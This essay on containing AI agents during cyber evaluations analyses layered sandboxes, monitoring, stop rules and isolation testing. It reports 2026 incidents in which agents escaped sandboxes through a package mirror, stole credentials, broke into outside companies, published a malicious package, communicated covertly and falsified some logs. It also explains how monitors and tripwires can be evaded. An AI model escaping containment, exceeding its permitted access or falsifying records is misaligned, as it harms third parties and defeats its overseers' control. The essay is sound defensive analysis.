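Buying the layers from different vendors helps, but the products may still share components. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression library. The flaw affected Node.js and Bun, which run JavaScript programs, and Envoy, which relays network traffic. A developer who put Envoy in front of a Node.js service would have had the same flaw in two products from different makers.

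Separate virtual machines usually share a processor. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes tests at OpenAI in which agents in different virtual machines passed messages to each other through shared hardware. The danger shouldn't be exaggerated, since OpenAI had told the agents to communicate and in most of these tests had pointed them to the channel or given them a method. Most of the channels were also slow and hard for the models to use. Still, a developer who separates runs by giving each its own virtual machine is relying on the hardware as well as the software.

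Layers with no parts in common can still fail together, because the same attacker may have the skill to defeat both. Suppose that one model in ten can get past each of two layers 10% of the time, and the other nine never can. Each layer's average failure rate is 1%, so if failures were independent, both layers would fail together 0.01% of the time. But the capable model gets past both 1% of the time (10% of 10%), so the average over all ten models is 0.1%, ten times the estimate. A compiler expert may find flaws in both a kernel and a hypervisor, but the same expertise doesn't help against a missing cable or a person who has to approve each new connection.

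### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI redesigned its research environment after the July incident. As an emergency measure on 20 July, it required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine and at first blocked all outbound network access. It also deleted the private links to its web cache and prevented the creation of new entry points from the internet.

Under the longer-term design in the August report, high-risk or untrusted code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. Two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the infrastructure of the whole cluster, limit what the code can contact. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that runs can still reach, so that none offers an easier way out. Detection systems monitor the remaining connections for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic.

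In its November 2026 account, OpenAI describes much the same structure, with sandboxes that limit privileges, virtual machines, and network and cloud perimeters around the cluster. It also warns against relying on sandboxing alone.

The 9 July attack shows what the second set of network controls could add. The outbound firewall blocked the direct route out for an agent that had taken over its host virtual machine, but the agent got around the firewall through the mirror. In the new design, an agent that takes over the host might defeat the sandbox's controls, but the cluster's controls should still apply. OpenAI has also removed the mirror from that environment. The company says it aims to leave even an agent that controls an entire cluster with few or no routes to the outside.

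Whether these layers are independent depends on details that a general description can't settle. A reviewer could start with the following pairs.

| Layers | What they might share | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine and network limits at the sandbox | The host, if it enforces both | Network limits on other equipment, as at the cluster |
| Network limits at the sandbox and at the cluster | One list of allowed destinations, or one team | Rules that different people write and review |
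| Gateways, firewalls and cloud settings | One cloud administrator account | Several accounts, none of them usable from a research machine |
| Containment and monitoring | One store of secrets | A separate store for the monitoring credentials |
| Virtual machines of different runs | Processor and storage | Separate hardware for the riskiest runs |

An incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced this design, suggests that the second row deserves particular attention. According to Diario TI, an agent in training found that the name server in its environment forwarded queries to the outside, and used it to put questions to a public chatbot. Either the second set of network controls was not yet working there, or both sets allowed the same lookups. Two teams writing rules for different products can both forget name lookups. OpenAI has since limited such lookups to approved domains and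 record types, and added blocks at two independent layers.

In October, OpenAI published a further account of how the design enforces isolation with defence in depth. Diario TI lists restricted containers, small virtual machines, identity controls, traffic filters, network segments and systems that halt a dangerous run. Some outside connections remain because OpenAI needs them to operate and monitor its experiments. These descriptions all come from the company, and Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have cautioned that they have not verified all the fixes.

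OpenAI's design addresses the main failure of July by treating shared services as part of the boundary and putting a second network control outside the sandbox. It is harder to say how many of its layers would still hold if an attacker stole one administrator account, and that matters more than the total number of layers.

### Friction and hard barriers

Some critics of layered security would rather have one barrier that an attacker can't get past than several that only slow it down. Carlini and colleagues give them some support. They argue that measures whose value comes "primarily from friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker, because a model running at large scale can get through the tedious steps of an attack quickly.

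CrowdStrike's check on shell commands compares each command with known dangerous patterns, so it partly makes attacks harder rather than preventing them. CrowdStrike says that a sufficiently new kind of command could get past the check, and it relies on network and process restrictions to stop what the check misses.

If an agent keeps its progress and nobody stops it, one strong barrier can delay it longer than many weak ones. Ten layers that each let through 1 attempt in 100 delay the agent by about 1,000 attempts in total, while a single barrier that lets through 1 attempt in 100,000 delays it by about 100,000. Matching that delay would take 1,000 of the weaker layers.

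A developer may be wrong about which barriers are hard. Carlini and colleagues give KASLR as an example of a hard barrier. It randomises where the kernel keeps its code and data in memory, so that an attacker who can change the memory doesn't know what to change. But they also report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws into a working exploit of the Linux kernel, and in at least one case it used a flaw to bypass KASLR. KASLR is hard only in the sense that patience alone won't defeat it, because the attacker also has to find another flaw.

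Friction only delays an attacker, while a hard barrier holds until the attacker discovers a way past it. As agents get faster, friction provides less protection, but a hard barrier stays largely effective unless agents also get better at making such discoveries. They have been getting better at that too, so a barrier that was hard for last year's models may only slow this year's.

The results on Linux also show that the attacker's starting position matters. Mythos Preview found many kernel flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't turn any of them into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's defence in depth. The successful exploits started from an ordinary user account on the same machine. An agent under test already runs code on a machine, so it has the stronger starting position against that machine's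 kernel. Its position is weaker against a kernel on another machine that it can reach only through a narrow interface. This favours designs like Airlock, which puts the supervisor in a separate virtual machine. These results are for one model in April 2026, though, and stronger models have appeared since.

Weak filters cannot replace a hard barrier, however many are combined, so every route out should have at least one hard barrier. A second hard barrier of a different kind protects the developer if the first is weaker than they judged. Removing a network connection is among the hardest barriers, but it closes only the routes that used that connection. Measures that only slow the agent are still useful alongside monitoring, because each extra failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the agent.

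### Security software as a target

Every layer also adds software that an agent can attack. The OpenAI package mirror that agents used to get out in July was partly a security measure. After the incident, OpenAI reduced the outside connections of its training environment but kept some services for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports, from the company's October post, that OpenAI's own agents then found flaws in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has applied patches, tightened the network restrictions and told the vendors.

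Virtual machines need the same scrutiny. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from virtual machines, and that OpenAI then disclosed and fixed flaws in several of them.

The objection is stronger for some layers than for others, depending on what an agent could do after taking over the layer that it couldn't do if the layer didn't exist. Suppose a filter has no credentials and sits on the only cable between a sandbox and a mirror. An agent that takes it over can send the mirror whatever it likes, but it could have done that without the filter, so at worst the developer has wasted some effort. A log collector with administrator rights or its own internet connection is riskier to add, because taking it over gives the agent a route that didn't exist before.

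Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of escaping through a certain route, and a new layer reduces this to 0.01%. If the layer's own software also opens a new route with a 0.5% chance of escape, the total chance is about 0.51%, so the layer roughly halves the risk instead of reducing it a hundredfold as the developer expected. If the new route had a 1% chance, the layer would make the sandbox slightly less secure.

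Each new layer should therefore have few privileges and no connections it doesn't need. Monitoring software often breaks this rule because it needs access to everything it monitors and a connection for sending reports. A one-way connection that carries records out of the test environment and accepts no commands from it can limit the damage, but the program that reads the records may still contain a flaw.

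### Counting the layers that remain

A long list of controls can make people careless. An engineer may leave a known flaw unfixed because six other layers are supposed to stop whoever exploits it, while the people responsible for those layers reason the same way about their own flaws. CrowdStrike notes that the value of human approval depends on operators studying the context of a request instead of approving by reflex. Operators who trust the layers behind the approval have less reason to study it.

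Layers of defence may also be missing from the route an attacker uses. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave an outsider complete control of certain servers. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable after reading the code, because operating systems usually have protections against flaws of this type. None of those protections applied to that piece of code, and they noticed this only because the model had tried to exploit it.

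The same thing happened on a larger scale in July. The Stack's *openai predicted hugging face attack* points out that, by OpenAI's account, the agents left the sandboxes through the package mirror, which they had permission to use, so the sandbox design was not the problem.

The number of layers that remain after the worst single failure is a better measure of a defence than the total number. For each harm, such as an agent reaching the internet, a developer can take each credential, kernel, service and administrator account in turn, assume the agent has taken it over, and count the barriers that remain. The lowest count is the measure for that harm. In OpenAI's July environment it was zero, because an agent that controlled the mirror faced no further barrier to the internet. In the setup CrowdStrike describes, it seems to be one, because an agent that controlled the network gateway would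 still have to get through the virtual machine's network connection, while one that escaped the virtual machine would face only the network controls.

A developer can check part of this count by experiment. Tom's Hardware reports that in OpenAI's October tests, some agents started outside their sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of the host, and had to try to reach the internet from there. If these agents had started inside the sandbox, they would mostly have tested the inner layers again, and few would have got far enough to test the outer ones.

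## Detecting a breach and stopping the run in time

A barrier that only delays an agent can still prevent harm if somebody notices the attack and stops the agent before it gets through. The developer therefore needs to know how long the barrier is likely to hold and how long its staff take to respond.

### Time-based security

The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered formulas for this comparison. In a later article, Schwartau gives the main one as:

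P > D + R

A barrier is sufficient if the time it holds (P) is longer than the time it takes to detect the attack (D) plus the time it takes to react and stop it (R). People already judge bank vaults this way, by how long a burglar with a certain kind of torch would need to cut through the door.

Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop whose window breaks at the first blow, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second (D) and the police need about two minutes (R), which gives the thieves 121 seconds. When P is zero, the shop is exposed for D + R, and the most it can lose is what the thieves can carry off in that time. Schwartau recommends assuming that P is zero for computer networks too, because nobody can measure how long a firewall will hold against a new attack. In another article, Schwartau argues that faster detection and reaction let a defender rely less on protection of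 unknown strength.

He splits the reaction into notifying someone, getting that person to where they can act, and fixing the problem. If detection takes 10 seconds and these steps take 2, 5 and 2 minutes, an intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He adds that notification alone sometimes takes as long as 64 hours, from five o'clock on Friday afternoon to nine on Monday morning. He also wants managers to agree in advance how to react to each kind of alert. He has seen companies come almost to a standstill during an attack because they had no such policy.

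### How iteration shortens the time available

Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder needs an average of 2,000 attempts to get past a barrier. A human expert who makes ten attempts an hour needs 200 hours. An agent that makes three a minute needs about 11 hours, and a hundred agents that share everything they learn need about 7 minutes, which is less than the 9 minutes and 10 seconds in Schwartau's example. Real agents would take longer because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. The engineer on call needs the same amount of time in every case to wake up, read the alert and decide what to do.

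P can also fall to zero after the first break-in. This happened on 19 July, when agents used the key material left on OpenAI's package mirror. A developer should therefore not assume that a second intrusion will take as long as the first.

People can't make up the difference by reading everything. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) calculates that a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action recovered from the attack on Hugging Face would need 147 hours. The actions took place over about 108 hours, according to times quoted by Schneier on Security. Docker sells container software and has an interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic is right. Two reviewers working without breaks could have kept up with these actions, but it would have been harder to pick them out of everything else happening on the same systems.

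Hugging Face found the intrusion because language models were sorting its security data and connected several signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Even so, about 58 hours passed between the first theft of data from one of its production machines, early on Saturday 11 July, and the last recorded action on Monday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

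Responding to a breach also includes working out what happened. Hugging Face says that models analysed the attack log in hours instead of the usual days. The first models it tried didn't work, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the attack commands in the log. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready in advance.

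### The alerts at OpenAI in June and July 2026

OpenAI's monitoring raised three alerts about the agents' activity before the company stopped the tests.

| Alert | What set it off | What responders did | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network | Traced it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue | Failure to act |
| 5 July | Trouble at the package mirror, which had gone down the night before | Found the administrator takeover and rebuilt the mirror | Late detection, and a repair of only part of the problem |
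| 19 July | Unusual identity requests connected with the mirror | Stopped the tests | Late detection |

The first alert came by the end of the day after agents took administrator control of the mirror. Responders correctly traced the scanning to the test and found that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. But the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the agents kept control for another week.

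Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using the message store and cases of forbidden internet access. Yet OpenAI says that in early July, nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message store or understand what the communication between agents meant.

On 5 July, responders took the mirror offline, but they treated the incident mainly as a compromised service, and cyber tests resumed two days later. Agents found a new route to the internet that night.

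OpenAI lists no further alert until 19 July, after agents had already broken into Hugging Face. On 9 July, OpenAI's firewall blocked an outbound connection from a virtual machine that an agent had taken over. A blocked connection from a machine that has no reason to make one is among the easiest signals to monitor, but OpenAI does not report that this one raised an alarm. Hugging Face published news of its intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data, and found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July.

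The new route opened at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and responders began stopping the tests 11 days and 17.5 hours later, at 17:37 on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 on the last day, so detection took about 98% of this time. The monitoring was slightly worse than this figure suggests, because later activity set off the alert, not the route itself.

In the remaining 5 hours and 34 minutes, agents read OpenAI's stored cloud secrets (2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert), took over a host machine (after nearly 4 hours) and created a new administrator account (after 4 hours and 45 minutes). Stopping the tests within an hour of the alert could have prevented all three. But responders first had to connect the alert with a test, which they could have done faster if every identity request had included the name of the run that made it.

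The delay was 22 days from the correct alert of 27 June. Better sensors would have helped in mid-July but not on 27 June, when the responders knew enough to stop the test but decided to let it continue. The remedy for that failure is a rule about when to stop and somebody with the authority to apply it.

### Signals and where to collect them

An agent that takes over a machine can usually stop that machine's sensors or change what they report. Each component should therefore be monitored from somewhere the agent would still have to break into after taking over that component.

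| Signal | What should raise an alarm | Where to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | New destinations, refused connections, unusual volumes | A gateway outside both the sandbox and the services it uses |
| Host activity | A program gaining administrator rights or leaving its container | Below the agent's virtual machine, with records sent to another computer at once |
| Identity and cloud control | New accounts, unusual token requests, changed network rules | The identity and cloud services, with the logs in a separate account |
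| Tripwires | Any use at all | An alarm outside the sandbox, with only the decoy inside |
| Actions and written reasoning | Plans or attempts to leave the task's limits | The harness or the model's server, outside the sandbox |

Shared services that do one simple job are the easiest to monitor. GitLab points out that traffic at a package proxy is monotonous, with short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed. It suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, a series of requests for packages that don't exist, and any call to an administrative function. Alerts for administrative calls should be especially reliable, since no run needs to make one.

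Alerts on failed escape attempts can give responders time to act before one succeeds. An alert on the three failed attempts to get out through OpenAI's rebuilt mirror on 6 July could have given them more than a day's warning. Waiting for visible damage would have been a poor strategy because, as a Hugging Face employee told Fortune, every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud was only a simulation, which shows what a command would do without running it.

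A sensor on the host can detect an agent leaving its container. The agent may then take over the host, so the sensor's records must already be on another computer, as with Airlock's protected log. That computer should also raise an alarm if the records stop arriving.

Identity and cloud services record what an agent does with stolen credentials, even when the machine it is using looks normal. This type of signal finally alerted OpenAI on 19 July. The logs should be in an account whose credentials no research machine holds.

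A tripwire is a decoy file, credential or address, such as a password for a server that doesn't exist. No legitimate task touches it, so it causes few false alarms. OpenAI is now adding tripwires to its research environment. In a cyber test, each run should have its own decoys, so that an alarm identifies the run and agents in different runs gain less from warning each other. The alarm has to go off elsewhere, for example at the identity service that refuses the false password. A tripwire detects only agents that touch it, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that there has been no breach.

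The agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. It can also show whether an odd command is part of the assigned task, which is hard to judge from network traffic when the task is to attack something. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several stages. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the reasoning, the tool use and the whole sequence of events.

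OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company requires it for all training by reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for all tool use by its Astra models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not revealed what share of its total computing this covers. Before the incident, the company had concentrated its monitoring elsewhere, including on its internal coding agents. Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. Such reviews happen too late to stop a breach under way, though they can help with the next test.

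### The new rules for stopping

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitor detecting something concerning. If the monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

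Under this rule, the staff on call would need a good reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. The rule still has a loophole if "false alarm" can mean "this is only one of our own tests", since responders had correctly traced the June alert to a test. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviour that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. On a plain reading, that list would cover what responders found in June. The company also plans to specify who may order a pause and who must approve a restart.

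OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if the people on call don't respond to a page within a short time. It is also developing tools that find and stop runs by workload, agent or task. The need for these tools became clear in July. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down everything using the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version that had been running with little traffic.

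A stop order should cut off the model and delete the machines it was using. Cutting off the model stops new commands to the harness, but programs the agent has already started can keep running, as some agents' reporting scripts did in July. The control that carries out the order must be outside the research environment, for the same reason the monitoring records must be.

Anthropic's rule automates the first decision. The company built a classifier that looks for aggressive probing of the sandbox, escape attempts and unexpected internet access while an agent is working. It blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. D + R is then close to zero for any violation the classifier recognises, so even a weak barrier holds long enough. If the classifier misses a violation, the developer depends on the other signals and on people.

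Anthropic has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run continuously. The monitor should check the agent's actions against what the exercise permits, and it should end the exercise and alert a person if the agent goes beyond those limits. These limits matter because the same scan can be the assigned task on one machine and an attack on another.

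### Whether an hour is fast enough

GitLab, citing OpenAI and Hugging Face, reports that agents compromised the package proxy within roughly the first half hour of the test. Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives that figure, and the earliest runs in Greenblatt's data suggest a much longer time of three hours. The half-hour figure is therefore best treated as unconfirmed.

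Whether OpenAI's hour is short enough also depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. The table counts time from the start of those earliest runs, at around 21:00 UTC on 7 July.

| Event | Approximate time after the first runs |
|---|---|
| Agents reach the public internet | 3 hours |
| They run code in an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud service | 35 hours |
| They take the first data from a Hugging Face production machine | 80 hours |
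| They run their first command on such a machine | 91 hours |

An hour would have been enough to protect Modal's customer and Hugging Face, with a lot of time to spare. It might also have been enough to keep the agents off the internet if they needed three hours to get there, but not if they needed 30 minutes.

However, the hour starts when the monitor finds something, and OpenAI has set no limit on how long the agents may be at work before that, so part of D in Schwartau's formula has no limit. If the monitor had taken two and a half hours to notice the first probes of the mirror, the agents would have been out before the hour ended. Only an automatic block is fast enough for a barrier that agents may breach this quickly, while a person can decide about the slower stages. The next generation of agents will probably need less time for those stages too, so a developer should recalculate the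 margin for each new model.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the models wrote their intentions openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its methods for finding this kind of behaviour, and a monitor usually does better on a case its designers have studied than on new ones. "More than a day" is also vague, because a page on the morning of 9 July would satisfy it, and by then agents had been on the internet for more than 24 hours.

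No outsider has confirmed the claim, because the inquiry by Greenblatt and his colleagues did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned repairs. The claim is good evidence that the signals were detectable, but weaker evidence about how the monitor will perform against an agent that behaves differently. A page also won't stop the run if the people who receive it decide to let the test continue, as they did in June.

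### False alarms and unreliable reasoning

Breaches are rare compared with harmless runs, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 runs out of 10,000 involve a breach, and the monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. It then raises about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. Checking them at 30 minutes each takes about 55 hours, and a person who has dismissed the last 20 alarms will be inclined to dismiss the next one.

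Anthropic has seen something similar when reviewing training tasks. Its automated reviews flag tasks that a model could cheat on, and a person decides what to do about each flag. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

A false alarm does much less harm if it only ends one run. In the example, automatically ending every flagged run would lose 1% of the harmless runs, which a tester can repeat. Staff could then examine most flags during working hours and be paged only for severe cases, such as a triggered tripwire or an unexpected connection to the internet. Pausing the whole test would be reasonable in those cases, because an agent that got that far may already have told other agents how to do the same.

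If testers count every run that a monitor ends early as a failure, they could make a model look less capable than it is, because the stopped agents are likely to include some of the most inventive ones. Testers should report how many runs the monitor ended and what the agents were attempting at the time.

A model's written reasoning is useful only as long as it reflects what the model is going to do. OpenAI found that its models were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated grader, but training could change this. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden plan, the model may learn to stop mentioning the plan but still carry it out. Anthropic tries to avoid training on written reasoning for this reason, but discovered this year that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its training runs. It also uses a modified version of its classifier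 during training, with changes meant to avoid rewarding the model for evading the classifier.

OpenAI's classifiers partly avoid the problem by examining the model's internal activity as well as its text, although the company acknowledges that this method has limits. The records can also be unreliable. Greenblatt and his colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of some of them, though OpenAI says the agents did not falsify the logs its monitors see. Network and identity signals remain useful when the reasoning reveals nothing, because an agent has to send traffic to reach another system.

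## Checking that the isolation is real

A stated boundary is one that somebody has said exists. A configured boundary has a rule or device meant to enforce it. A tested boundary is one that somebody has tried and failed to cross from the inside. In the first seven months of 2026, agents from four AI developers reached real systems from tests that should have had no internet access. The developers believed the descriptions of the connection in their prompts or their partner's plans, and nobody had checked it carefully enough to find that it was open.

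### A scale of enforcement

In the TechRadar opinion piece *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder complains that people use "sandboxed" for very different things, and recommends a scale from 0 to 4 for telling them apart. The scale comes from *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* by georgebuilds, a developer who scored 26 products on seven layers, including the network, the file system and the handling of credentials. A longer version, which aliathiullah reposted in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the levels roughly as follows.

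| Level | What enforces the boundary | Example for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing | An open connection |
| 1, cooperative | A convention that the agent's program can ignore | A setting that asks programs to use a filter |
| 2, software | A separate program that the agent can't bypass from inside, but an operator can reconfigure | A filter that all traffic has to pass through |
| 3, kernel | The operating system's kernel, through rules that nobody can loosen during the session | A kernel filter on addresses |
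| 4, structural | Hardware, or the absence of the thing the agent would need | No network device |

A sentence in a prompt cannot enforce a restriction. "You should not access the internet" is level 1 at best, because the taxonomy counts advisory restrictions as cooperative. "You do not have internet access" doesn't reach level 1, because it doesn't forbid anything. Tech Trenches, a software newsletter, reports that its author gave a coding agent a rule in capital letters against publishing changes without permission. The agent had the access rights to publish, and did so anyway.

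The levels describe the kind of enforcement and are a poor guide to how hard that enforcement is to defeat. For example, level 4 includes both a sandbox with no network device and a small virtual machine. An agent can't exploit a missing network device, but OpenAI's agents have escaped from hardened virtual machines. A high score on one layer is also weak evidence that the others are secure. According to georgebuilds, the most common set-up combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and credentials that the agent can read.

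The taxonomy gives each score a separate grade for its evidence. The best evidence is a hands-on test, followed by the product's source code, its documentation, and inference from sources such as marketing pages. TechRadar notes that nearly all the published scores come from documents. Almost all of them therefore describe boundaries that have been stated or configured but not tested.

### The open connection at Irregular

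Irregular is a security company that builds and runs cyber tests for several AI developers. In its capture-the-flag exercises, an agent receives a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to retrieve a secret string.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from a test through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this prompted the company to search its own records. It began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, all involving Irregular's test environments. Anthropic had told the model in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

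Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, because the fictional target had the same name as the company's website. In every run it recognised that the company was real, and it continued anyway. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
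- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

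Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from its tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, apparently using only a basic weakness. The model had also found and used credentials for the site.

Tech Trenches describes the other two cases. Meta confirmed to Reuters that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies, using guessed passwords at one and exposed credentials at the other two. Google says the model stopped each time and nothing was harmed, and gives this as its reason for not publishing the incidents earlier.

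| Developer | When it happened | Who found it | Time unnoticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | Anthropic, by 24 July | About three months for the earliest | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | About seven months | 9 September |
| OpenAI | By late July | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | Unclear | 4 August |
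| Meta | By late July | Irregular, which told the developers in late July | Unclear | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular, which told the developers in late July | Two to three months | 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked |

The last two rows rely on Irregular's statement that it notified all the developers concerned in late July. Google may have noticed its incidents earlier.

Tech Trenches counts nine intrusions: four by Anthropic's models, three by Google's, and one each by OpenAI's and Meta's. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which originated in a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. Both accounts attribute the incidents to unintended internet access.

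### Why it took so long

Irregular says the intrusions occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hidden among the many attacks that the exercises called for. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

Anthropic's usual reviews of a sample of transcripts were unlikely to find the six bad runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 runs has about a 4% chance of including any of them, and even a random sample of 10% of the runs would miss all six more than half the time.

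The open connection was much easier to find than the intrusions. It was presumably there in every run in the affected environments, including runs where the agent never used it, so one attempt to contact an outside server before the first run would probably have revealed it.

Even the July review depended on knowing which environments were connected, because Anthropic searched the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic says its automated search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that turned out to have internet access, including that of the January incident. The incident came to light only when staff were collecting transcripts for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further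 case as serious as the four.

The false statement in the prompts may also have made the models' behaviour worse. In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong, because it had relied on what the models said they believed. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that the prompt gave them an excuse.

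Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one with Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Testing the connection directly avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on what the model writes.

### Ordinary failure or new capability

Some security specialists see the incidents of 2026 as ordinary configuration failures. The TechRadar article argues that breaking out of a badly built sandbox is easy and proves little. Tech Trenches points out that one failure at one supplier became public on four different days, which made it look as if models were breaking out of their sandboxes more and more often. Irregular adds that the website in its main incident lacked several common protections, so most leading models could have exploited it easily.

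Others see a new capability in the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* treats them as signs of an industry-wide trend. In its technical report, OpenAI describes its agents' cyber abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape". OpenAI has an interest in this reading, since people more readily excuse a company for missing an unprecedented attack than a familiar one.

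The Irregular cases support the first reading, because the models got out through an open connection and then used basic techniques. OpenAI's main incident supports the second, because its agents had no direct internet access and escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package mirror.

The TechRadar article applies the first reading to OpenAI as well, and claims that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. This is partly right, since OpenAI could have removed the mirror's own internet connection. But the container's network rules worked as OpenAI intended, with no route left open by mistake, and a simple check from inside the container would have found no internet access.

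The incident at Irregular also depended on the model's capability, since an open connection does no harm until an agent can use it. Mythos 5 persisted through several failed approaches before it found an email provider that PyPI accepted, registered an account and published the package. A much weaker model would probably have stopped trying. Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind today, but that this may change as models improve.

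The two kinds of failure need different tests. A connection check would find the open network connection at Irregular in seconds, but only someone looking for unknown flaws might find the route that OpenAI's agents used.

### Tests of named invariants

Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* advises defenders to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have proved that their containment prevents it. To prove this, a developer first has to write down the conditions that must always hold, which engineers call invariants. The invariants below are specific enough to test, unlike "the sandbox is secure".

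| Invariant | Test |
|---|---|
| No machine in the exercise can contact the internet | From each machine, try to reach an outside server that the tester controls |
| The package mirror cannot open outside connections | Make the same attempt from the mirror itself |
| No run can read what another run has written | Write a marked file in one run and look for it from another |
| No credential in the sandbox works on the cloud control systems | Try each credential there and expect a refusal |
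| Alarms reach the people on call | Set off a harmless one and time its arrival |

Before each run, testers should check the isolation from where the agent will start, using the same container image, user account and network. They should also check it from the other machines in the exercise, because the agent is supposed to break into some of them. In Anthropic's account of the Irregular incidents, machines that Claude accessed during the exercise had live internet access. The check has to cover DNS lookups and both IPv4 and IPv6, since a firewall may have separate rules for each. If the check fails or doesn't finish, the run should not start.

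If nothing arrives at the outside server, the sandbox may be sealed or the check may be broken. The tester should therefore open a connection to that server from a copy of the environment and confirm that the check detects it.

The names of fictional targets also need to be checked against real ones. Irregular had looked for real companies with the same name as its fictional target, but had missed a little-known website. It now plans to repeat the checks before each run, since people keep registering new websites. Website endings such as .test, which internet standards reserve for testing, would avoid the problem, but they might also reveal to the model that the target is fictional.

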